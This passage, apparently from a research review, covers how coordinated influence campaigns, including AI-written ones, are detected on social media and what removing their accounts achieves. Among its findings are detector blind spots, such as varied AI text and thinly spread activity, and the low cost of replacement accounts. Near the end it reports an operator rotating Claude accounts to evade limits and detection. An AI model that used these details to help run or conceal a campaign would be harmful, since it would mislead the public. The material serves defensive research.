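In a comparison of the two approaches on the same networks, centrality raised precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign, by 0.42 on average and found about as many of the campaign's accounts. With a strict cut-off, precision exceeded 99 per cent. Two accounts can be very similar by coincidence, but coincidence is a less likely explanation when one account resembles hundreds of others. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) applied the same approach to accounts sharing links about the 2024 US election.

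Merging the networks helped because campaigns behaved differently. The text network included 90 per cent of the Russian campaign accounts but only 32 per cent of the Chinese ones, while the merged network included 84 to 97 per cent of each country's campaign accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) also found that different traces revealed groups with little overlap. Its 11 coordinated groups contained a total of 542 accounts, or 1.1 per cent of the 49,333 that showed any similarity to another account.

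These accuracy figures may be too high, however. Luceri and colleagues had the campaign accounts' complete histories, averaging about 5,100 tweets each, but only about 80 tweets for each ordinary user. An account with 5,100 tweets has many more chances to match someone else, and the best version of the method didn't correct for this because it ignored how strong each link was. Part of the difference in centrality may therefore reflect how much data the researchers had on each account. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that random samples of ordinary users often inflate bot detectors' results, and recommends testing the detectors on ordinary people who post as often as bots do.

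Eigenvector centrality can also miss a smaller campaign. Suppose a similarity network contains two unconnected groups, 100 activists and 50 false accounts, and each account is linked to every other account in its group. Each round of the computation multiplies an activist's score by 99 and a false account's score by 49. After ten rounds, the false accounts' scores are less than a thousandth of the activists'. A strict cut-off would flag every activist and none of the false accounts. Splitting the network into clusters first and ranking accounts within each one would avoid this.

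### Accounts that drop out before the comparison

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts, so analysts often cut the data before they compute any similarities. Nizzoli and colleagues had tweets from 1,179,659 users, who form almost 700 billion pairs. They kept only "superspreaders", which they defined as the 1 per cent of users who reposted the most. That left 10,782 users and about 58 million pairs.

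According to *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021), which used the same filter on the same election, those users shared 3.9 million tweets in a month, or about 360 each. They accounted for 39 per cent of all tweets and 44 per cent of reposts, so the filter works well for studying the most active users. But a campaign of a thousand accounts that each reposted 50 times would have added 50,000 reposts to the debate, and probably none of its accounts would have passed the filter and appeared in the similarity network.

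The filter selects accounts by activity rather than popularity, so a campaign whose accounts repost constantly would pass it even if they had no followers. The filter is most likely to miss campaigns that spread their activity thinly over many accounts.

Later research has the same gap. *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023) counts as coordinated only the 5,438 superspreaders whose score was above the median. Di Marco and colleagues also relied on this selection when they measured influence after detection in UK cascades, so their results provide little evidence about less active accounts.

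Analysts can save computing time without dropping the quiet accounts by comparing only accounts that have at least one trace in common, since all other pairs have a similarity of zero. A link that five accounts shared produces only ten pairs to check, and rare links are also the most informative.

### Looking for whole groups

Some methods search directly for a group instead of ranking accounts. One looks for the part of a network with the most links per account. Suppose a network contains a celebrity linked to 200 people who have no other links, and 50 false accounts that all link to each other. The celebrity has the highest degree, 200 against 49. But the celebrity's group has only about one link per account, while the false accounts have 1,225 links among them, or 24.5 per account. A search for the densest group therefore finds the false accounts.

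A simple version of the search repeatedly removes the account with the fewest links, then returns the densest group left at any step. But every network has a densest part, even one with random links. Iannucci and colleagues found that, for nearly every type of behaviour, such searches returned groups significantly denser than chance, whether or not those groups matched the real operation. A dense group may consist of fans, news outlets or another campaign, so density alone is poor evidence that an investigator has found the right accounts.

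#### Learning who influences whom

*Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes AMDN-HAGE, a neural network trained to find groups without choosing a trace in advance. It uses only account names and posting times. Each post, with the replies and reposts that follow it, becomes a sequence such as "Ann at 9:00, Ben at 9:04, Cem at 11:30".

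The model learns to predict which account will act next, and when, from earlier activity. If Ben's activity regularly helps predict Cem's, the model assigns Ben a strong influence on Cem. The model also represents each account as a point and sorts the points into groups. Training alternates between improving the predictions and improving the groups. An unusually small or compact group may be a coordinated campaign.

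Sharma and colleagues tested it on 312 accounts belonging to Russia's Internet Research Agency and 1,713 ordinary accounts that discussed the 2016 US election. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.94, depending on how they formed the final groups. Other methods that didn't learn from known campaign accounts scored between 0.54 and 0.69. In the model, influence was strongest between pairs of campaign accounts and also faded fastest between them.

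At its standard cut-off, the model found 56 per cent of the campaign accounts, and 94 per cent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. Among the dataset's 2,025 accounts, it correctly flagged about 174 and wrongly flagged about 11. But campaign accounts made up 15 per cent of the dataset, 312 in all. If the same 312 were hidden among a million ordinary users, and the model wrongly flagged ordinary users at the same rate, it would produce about 6,400 false alarms, and fewer than 3 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign.

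Sharma and colleagues also ran the model on 119,298 accounts that had discussed COVID-19, where nobody knew which accounts, if any, belonged to a campaign. It picked out two suspicious groups, and Twitter had suspended about 12 per cent of the accounts in each, compared with 7.5 per cent overall. This is modest support for the model, since Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons. The model doesn't use the text of posts, so AI-written text shouldn't affect it directly. But people ran the accounts in the Russian campaign, and AI-run accounts may time their actions differently.

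#### Few links to real users

Other methods use follower or friendship networks. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) lists detection from social network information as one of three main approaches to finding bots, alongside human judgement and machine learning. One version assumes that an operator can easily connect false accounts to each other but has to persuade real people to connect to them.

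The method starts from accounts known to be real and follows random connections for a few steps. If few connections lead from real users to the false accounts, these walks will rarely reach the false accounts. Suppose 100,000 real users and 1,000 false accounts have 20 connections each, but only 50 connections join the two groups. At each step, a walk among real users has a 50 in 2 million chance of crossing to a false account. After ten steps, only about 0.025 per cent of walks are at a false account. False accounts make up about 1 per cent of the network, so an analyst would see that the walks reach them far less often than expected.

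This fails if real people accept the false accounts as friends. If each false account has ten real friends, 10,000 connections link false accounts to real ones, and after ten steps about 1 per cent of walks are at a false account, as would be expected if those accounts were real. The fox8 bots that Yang and Menczer studied got about four-fifths of their followers from outside the botnet. Some of those followers may also have been fake, but the botnet was still connected to the rest of Twitter.

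### Tests on AI-written campaigns

Most of these methods have been shown to work on campaigns run by people. Varied content and timing weaken similarity signals, and AI makes such variety easy to produce. Researchers have therefore begun to test detectors on AI-written campaigns where they already know which accounts belong to the campaign.

Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Transformation*, found that simple similarity measures no longer detected campaigns written by language models. They tried classifying each message as AI-written or human and looking for surges over time. Their classifiers were unreliable for single messages but could still reveal a campaign that spread a lot of artificial content at once.

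Weak evidence about single messages can become strong when added up across many. Suppose a classifier flags 80 per cent of AI-written messages and 10 per cent of human ones. If 1 per cent of all messages are AI-written, fewer than 8 per cent of the flagged messages are, so a single flag is weak evidence that a message is AI-written. But if people wrote all of 200 messages posted on one topic in one hour, the classifier should flag about 20, and more than 35 would be very unlikely. If AI wrote half of them, it should flag about 90.

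*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) develops this into a method for finding small campaigns, or "micro-campaigns". The method adds up the classifier's results by time, user and topic. To compare classifiers, Grimme inserted messages written by GPT into real data streams, and RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, did best. The method recovered clear patterns in synthetic campaign scenarios. In real data from the 2024 US presidential election, it found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

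The election result is harder to interpret than the tests because nobody knows the true authors. The classifier's mistakes may also cluster by topic. If it tends to flag formulaic writing, a topic that attracts press releases or non-native speakers could look like a campaign. Many people now use AI to write their own posts, so a surge of AI-written text on one topic doesn't show that one operator produced it.

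#### Hidden campaigns in real Telegram data

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) shows more precisely where similarity works. The study collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025, and added 5, 10 or 20 artificial channels. A language model wrote all of the artificial channels' posts, some promoting invented claims and the rest resembling ordinary posts about the news.

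Of five detectors tested, the three based on identical text, shared links or synchronised posting each worked almost perfectly when the campaign left the trace it detects, and about as well as guessing when it didn't. A fourth, which compared words and phrases, still worked to some extent when the wording varied.

The best detector compared the meanings of posts. It used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers, even if one was in English and the other in Russian. For each pair of channels, it counted closely matching posts made within six hours of each other, then adjusted for how much each channel posted. Without that adjustment, large news channels ranked above the campaign because they covered the same events. For every campaign that promoted its claims intensively, the AUC rounded to 1.00, and at least 87 per cent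 of the top n channels belonged to the campaign, where n is the number of channels in the campaign.

For the two less intensive campaigns, the AUC was still 0.94 and 0.87, but on average only 10 and 3 per cent of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. An AUC of 0.94 means that about 6 per cent of ordinary channels outrank the average campaign channel. With up to 195 ordinary channels, that is up to about 12, enough to fill the top ten. So an investigator who checks only the top of a ranking can find almost nothing, even when the ranking as a whole is good.

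Lowering the cut-off to catch 80 per cent of the harder campaign's channels also flagged 17 per cent of the ordinary ones, and these errors were very uneven:

| Type of ordinary channel | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

The detector flagged channels that relay the same sources, so a platform that relied on it might punish some political communities much more than others. The percentages are rough because some groups were small, with only eight Israeli channels. A detector that compared words and phrases produced a different pattern, wrongly flagging five of the eight Israeli channels during the war between Iran and Israel.

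#### When everyone else uses AI too

Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulation where AI agents also ran the ordinary channels. All the detectors failed. The AUC of the detector that compared meaning fell to about 0.6, because the ordinary agents were already about 40 times as similar to each other as real channels are. These agents all reacted to the same news in the style of the same model. The artificial channels also published more ordinary posts in this version, which diluted their signal.

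Detectors that researchers have tested only in simulations call for caution. In a simulation by Orlando and colleagues, ten campaign agents wrote more similar posts and reposted more of the same content when they knew who their teammates were. Those signals are useful if ordinary users differ from each other, but a simulation may not show how much real users differ. If real people increasingly let AI write their posts, real platforms could also become more like the simulation.

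When ordinary agents in the simulation could see the campaign's posts, some repeated its claims in their own words. The detector flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels in each run, and 6 to 11 of them had done this. A detector that uses only content may therefore fail to distinguish a campaign's members from the people it has persuaded. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest adding account history, changes in network position and the direction of influence.

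Some methods already combine text with network structure. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, a system that looks for AI-written spam reviews. FraudSquad adds a language model's numerical summary of each review's text to a network of reviews.

### What data can outside researchers still get?

All of these methods need many posts from many accounts, and measures of similarity are especially sensitive to missing posts. Suppose two accounts post the same 20 links, but a researcher has only a random 10 per cent of all posts. Each link has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the sample for a given account, but only a 1 per cent chance of appearing for both. The expected overlap falls from 20 links to 0.2, so the pair will usually seem unconnected. Such a sample may be useless for finding a campaign's members even if it is good enough to count the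 campaign's reposts.

Much of the research described here depended on access that no longer exists. Twitter published more than 141 datasets on state-backed operations from 21 countries, and Luceri and colleagues took their data on ordinary users from a collection that other researchers had made with Twitter's academic search tool. Twitter ended free academic access in 2023. In *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues had already blamed platforms' strict data-sharing rules for a lack of test cases and proposed building artificial campaigns from pieces of real ones.

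Telegram is more open in some ways. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used its official interface to download every message their chosen public channels posted in six months, including view counts and the source of each forwarded message. But Telegram publishes no data on the campaigns it removes, so researchers studying the platform have almost no confirmed cases to learn from.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from the largest platforms, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 provides two routes:

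| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can request | Data that anyone can see on the platform, in real time where technically possible | Other data that they need for an approved project |
| Who decides | The platform, under the regulators' supervision | The regulator in the EU country where the platform is based |
| Who can apply | Researchers without commercial interests, including those at non-profit bodies | Researchers at research organisations whom the regulator has vetted |

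In both cases, the research must concern what the law calls systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections and public debate. Applicants must disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The detailed rules for non-public data took effect in October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

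Most of the similarity methods need only public data (posts, account names and times), provided that the platform supplies complete records rather than a small sample. The route for non-public data could matter more for proving who runs a cluster. Records of how accounts were registered, or which devices they used, might show whether a cluster is a thousand activists or a thousand personas run by one operator. However, these records are sensitive personal data, and researchers have to justify requesting them before they know which accounts belong to the campaign.

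## What does removing the most central accounts achieve?

If a platform has time to check only some of a campaign's accounts before taking them down, it may start with the most central. The effect depends on how much of the campaign's spread passes through those accounts and how soon something else replaces them.

### Removing hubs from a whole network

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) generated two networks, each with 10,000 members and 20,000 connections. One had a heavy-tailed degree distribution. In the other, connections joined random pairs, so most members had a similar degree. They then deleted members, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average number of steps between the remaining members.

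In the heavy-tailed network, deleting 5 per cent of members at random did not change the average distance, because nearly all members had few connections. Deleting the best-connected 5 per cent doubled it. In the more even network, random and targeted deletion had nearly the same effect. The result for a map of the 6,209 networks that made up the Internet was similar to that for the heavy-tailed network. Deleting 2.5 per cent at random had no effect, but deleting the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled the average distance.

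Longer distances slow a message down but don't necessarily stop it. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, calculated how many members a network can lose at random before it falls into small pieces, and their result leads to a threshold for messages too. A message keeps spreading if its growth factor, p(κ − 1), is above 1, where κ is the average degree of an account that a message reaches. If a platform removes a share f of all accounts at random, each remaining account loses the same share of its neighbours on average. The message therefore dies out once

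p(κ − 1)(1 − f) < 1

In a flat network where every account has degree 10 and p is 0.2, the growth factor is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so the platform has to remove about 44 per cent of accounts. In a heavy-tailed network with a κ of 100, it has to remove about 80 per cent even if p is only 0.05. Cohen and colleagues put the Internet's breaking point at over 99 per cent.

Ranking by degree gives almost no advantage in the flat network, because every account starts with the same number of neighbours. After some removals, a few accounts have more neighbours left than others, so an analyst who keeps recalculating the ranking gains a little. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* likewise concludes that targeting the best-connected members of a network with evenly spread connections is about as efficient as choosing at random.

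A few hubs can change this greatly. In the earlier network, 99 of every hundred accounts have 10 connections and one has 100. If p is 0.1, the growth factor is about 1.7, and stopping the message by random removal would take 42 per cent of accounts. If the platform instead removes only the hubs, which are 1 per cent of accounts, the other accounts lose about 9 per cent of their connections. The growth factor then falls to 0.1 × 9 × 0.91, or about 0.82, which is low enough to stop the message.

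Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found a similar contrast in *Immunization of complex networks*, where they simulated an infection that people can catch repeatedly. Immunising a member has the same effect on spread as removing them. In a fairly even network with a mean degree of 6, immunising about 39 per cent of members at random ended the infection. In a heavy-tailed network with the same mean degree, immunising the best-connected 16 per cent or so was enough, but random immunisation failed unless it covered almost everyone.

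On a real platform, most of the hubs are popular users with no part in any campaign. The top 1 per cent on Bluesky is about 364,000 accounts. Lowering p is a milder option that works as well as removing accounts. *Evolution of networks* gives the same threshold whether members disappear or connections fail to transmit. In the flat example, lowering p from 0.2 to 0.11, perhaps by asking people to open an article before they repost it, would do as much as removing 44 per cent of accounts.

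### Removing only the campaign's accounts

A takedown normally removes the campaign's accounts and leaves everyone else in place. If a campaign has n accounts that contribute equally and reach different people, removing any k of them cuts the spread by a fraction k/n. In that case, a ranking helps only with finding the campaign's accounts, not with choosing which of them to remove.

The cut can be smaller or larger if the accounts share an audience. In the table, a platform removes 200 of a campaign's 1,000 accounts at random. The table includes only the people whom the campaign activates directly.

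| Audience | Cut in people activated |
|---|---|
| No shared followers | 20% |
| Each person follows five of the accounts, and each account succeeds 5% of the time | 18% |
| Each person follows five of the accounts, and each account succeeds 50% of the time | 5% |
| Each person follows three of the accounts and needs all three | 49% |

When accounts are persuasive and their audiences overlap, the remaining accounts make up for most of the influence lost in a takedown. The last row shows the opposite because each person must hear from all three sources to be persuaded, and all three survive only 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). An operator who aims just enough accounts at each person is therefore more vulnerable to a partial takedown than one who aims a few extra.

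All these figures apply to messages that die out on their own. If the growth factor is above 1, a few remaining accounts can set off the same cascade, so removing 990 of 1,000 accounts might change very little.

*Israel-Hamas War on X* simulates a takedown using data from real coordinated groups. These groups had widely reposted 191 posts, 12 of which were misleading. In total, 178 accounts had reposted the misleading posts 237 times. Removing the nine accounts with the most of these reposts would have eliminated 18.6 per cent of them, and removing the top 30 would have eliminated 37.1 per cent. Nearly every further removal would have eliminated only one repost, because 147 of the accounts had made just one each.

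That ranking requires someone to have already identified the misleading posts. When the researchers instead ranked accounts by how often they had reposted any of the 191 posts, removing the top accounts didn't fully suppress any of the misleading ones. The simulation counts only the groups' own reposts, so it doesn't show how many other people would not have seen the claims, and it assumes that nobody replaces the removed accounts.

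### How fast can an operator replace them?

Suppose a platform removes 200 of a campaign's 1,000 accounts in one day, and the operator opens 20 new ones a day. The campaign is back to full size after ten days. Over those ten days it is short by 100 accounts on average, so it loses 1,000 account-days of activity. A campaign of 1,000 accounts would otherwise have 30,000 account-days in a month, so removing 20 per cent of the accounts cuts the month's activity by about 3 per cent.

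New accounts are cheap to open. Platforms often send a verification code to a phone number, but operators can rent a number to receive it. This costs about ten US cents on average for an account on X, according to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*, so the 200 phone checks would cost about $20. The University of Cambridge, which tracks these prices, reports that fake accounts are almost as cheap to verify in the United States and Britain as in Russia. Prices are much higher in Japan and Australia because of the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo identification.

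Replacing an account's followers takes longer than replacing its phone number. If each new account is useless for its first 30 days, while it gathers followers, the loss in the example rises from 1,000 days of activity to 7,000. A campaign whose accounts only reply to popular posts or inflate someone else's view count avoids most of this delay.

Continuous removal works better than a single takedown. If the platform removes 10 per cent of the campaign's remaining accounts every day and the operator still adds 20 a day, the campaign shrinks to 200 accounts, where daily removals equal daily additions. In general, the campaign's size settles at the number of accounts added per day divided by the share removed per day. To stay at 1,000 accounts, the operator would have to open 100 a day, which would cost only about $10 in phone checks. But only 4 per cent of accounts would survive for 30 days,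 so few would build a following.

Spam on X shows how fast such turnover can be. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) identified 734,173 accounts among posts that X classed as Japanese, though the accounts posted mainly in Chinese. They mostly repeated the same texts as other accounts. X had suspended 96.8 per cent of them by the time the researchers checked. The median account was active for about 1.8 days, and new accounts were created a median of 8.9 seconds apart.

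The operators replaced the output lost to the suspensions. The accounts' share of all posts in the Japanese stream rose from 5.6 per cent in April 2025 to 22.8 per cent that June. But the operators didn't gain much of an outside audience. In the large cascades that the researchers could observe, most reactions came from other accounts in the same population.

This is only a rough guide to political campaigns, since political claims made up 0.038 per cent of the posts. Ichikawa and colleagues also couldn't tell when X suspended each account, and operators may have abandoned many of them before then.

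### Twitter's removals in January 2021

Replacing a famous account is much harder. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts, including President Donald Trump's. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Stefan McCabe and colleagues studied the effects by tracking how often about 550,000 American users shared links to sites known for misinformation. They had matched these users to voter records to make sure they were real people.

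*Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the share of posts containing such links dropped sharply after the removals. Some of the drop came from users who were not removed, because followers of the removed accounts shared less misinformation afterwards and many heavy sharers left Twitter by choice. *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024), a summary from the University of California, Riverside, adds that the number of "super sharers" in the panel, the top 0.1 per cent, fell by more than half from about 600. The number of users sharing QAnon conspiracy theories fell from about 650 to 200 within two weeks.

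McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate how much of the drop the removals caused, because the attack and the news coverage of it might also have changed what people posted. The result supports the idea that removing hubs with real followers can also reduce the spread of other accounts' posts. It is weaker evidence about a pool of fake accounts, which have fewer followers to influence and an operator who won't get discouraged and leave the platform.

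Existing accounts can also take over a removed hub's role. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, sorted the accounts that posted over 400 million tweets into 25 communities and examined their posts about vaccines. After the removals, the community that included Trump's account produced a much smaller share of vaccine tweets. From March 2021 to late 2022, however, the odds that a vaccine tweet came from a community of right-wing influencers were 3.6 times what earlier trends predicted, and 2.7 times for right-wing commentators. Reposts per follower also rose, by 12 per cent for the influencers and 88 per cent for the commentators.

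When one community's share of tweets falls, the others' shares rise, which may explain some of the increase but not the extra reposts per follower. The vaccine rollout happened during the same period, so Broniatowski and colleagues describe their results as associations. Their findings don't necessarily conflict with those of McCabe and colleagues, whose data ended in February 2021 and covered misinformation on every subject. The removals may have cut misinformation for some weeks before other accounts gained attention.

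Follow-up studies also found mixed results. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, tracked people surveyed before the removals. The news they shared became more polarised at first, then gradually more moderate. People can also move to other platforms. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* examines what happened when Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, in the same month. Use of similar sites grew so much that total activity across those sites and Parler was higher than before.

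### Real hubs that pass a campaign on

Some of the accounts that matter most to a campaign's reach belong to people who don't know the campaign exists. Suppose a campaign's 1,000 small accounts lead to 909 activations, as in the earlier example, and a real journalist with 100,000 followers then repeats the claim in good faith. With the same p of 0.05 and growth factor of 0.45, the journalist adds about 9,091 activations. Removing all 1,000 accounts after the journalist has posted can prevent at most 9 per cent of the total, but if the platform removes them early enough, the journalist may never see the claim.

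Data on the Israel-Hamas war show a similar imbalance. One coordinated group mostly reposted SoftWarNews, an anonymous Indonesian news account with over 120,000 followers, but supplied only 6 per cent of that account's reposts. The group's most shared post, a false claim that a woman named Shani Louk was alive in a Gaza hospital, received 44 of its 691 reposts from the group. Removing the group would have done little to reduce the spread of the account's posts or the false claim, unless the group's early reposts had brought them to other people's attention.

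Banning the hub would prevent more reposts, but it would punish someone outside the campaign and remove everything else they post. Even the leading spreaders of unreliable news in DeVerna and colleagues' data mostly shared other links. A private warning to the journalist or a label on the claim would be a better response. In the example, a warning that persuades one person not to post prevents ten times as many activations as a complete takedown.

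There is little evidence on how often such warnings succeed with large accounts. The closest is *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026), which reports that accounts with a false location became less active when users could see where accounts were really based. This suggests that giving users information can weaken a campaign without banning accounts, though the effect was on the deceptive accounts and not on the people who might repost them.

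### When the centre is outside the social network

A campaign can have a centre even if all its accounts on a platform have similar degree. If an analyst adds the operator's software to the network and connects it to every account it runs, the network becomes a star, which is the easiest kind to break up. But the platform's follower and repost data don't include the software.

Other records sometimes link a campaign's sites to its operator. Anthropic found that the French advertising agency's roughly 70 fake news sites shared one hosting set-up, whose identifier tied them all to one operator's Claude account. Finding the rest of the network would not have required ranking the sites' accounts on X. Anthropic banned the operator and gave the identifier and a list of the sites to other companies, which could then act against the sites and the accounts that promoted them.

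*Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* found comparable traces on Twitter in the records of which app sent each post. Different campaigns reused the same commercial posting services, and networks of apps acted in sync, which suggested central control. Adding app records to other signs of coordination improved detection modestly but consistently. X has since removed this information from its public data.

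Operators can replace AI accounts too. One man in rural Bangladesh ran a fake news operation through 29 Claude accounts, switching between them to avoid limits and detection. His program, "fake_news_3.py", requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions, and a second program scheduled video uploads to YouTube. Anthropic banned the accounts but expects him to try again, so it built detectors for the way his program behaves. Redesigning the whole process takes more work than opening another account, which an operator can do in minutes.

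In other campaigns, the AI account is not the centre. Russian operators used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, but OpenAI found that the institute's website was the core of the operation and that its articles didn't come from OpenAI's models. Of 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Banning the ChatGPT accounts stopped one source of promotional posts but left the website in place. However, investigating those posts led OpenAI to the rest of the campaign.

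Banning operators' accounts on AI services achieves least when the operators have another model to use. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. According to OpenAI, the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own equipment.

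When an operator runs an openly available model on their own machine, there is no AI account to ban and no company has a record of the requests. Defenders then have to rely on what the operator still needs from others, such as phone numbers, web hosting and platform accounts. Stricter checks on phone numbers could raise the price of each replacement account, though they wouldn't identify the operator.
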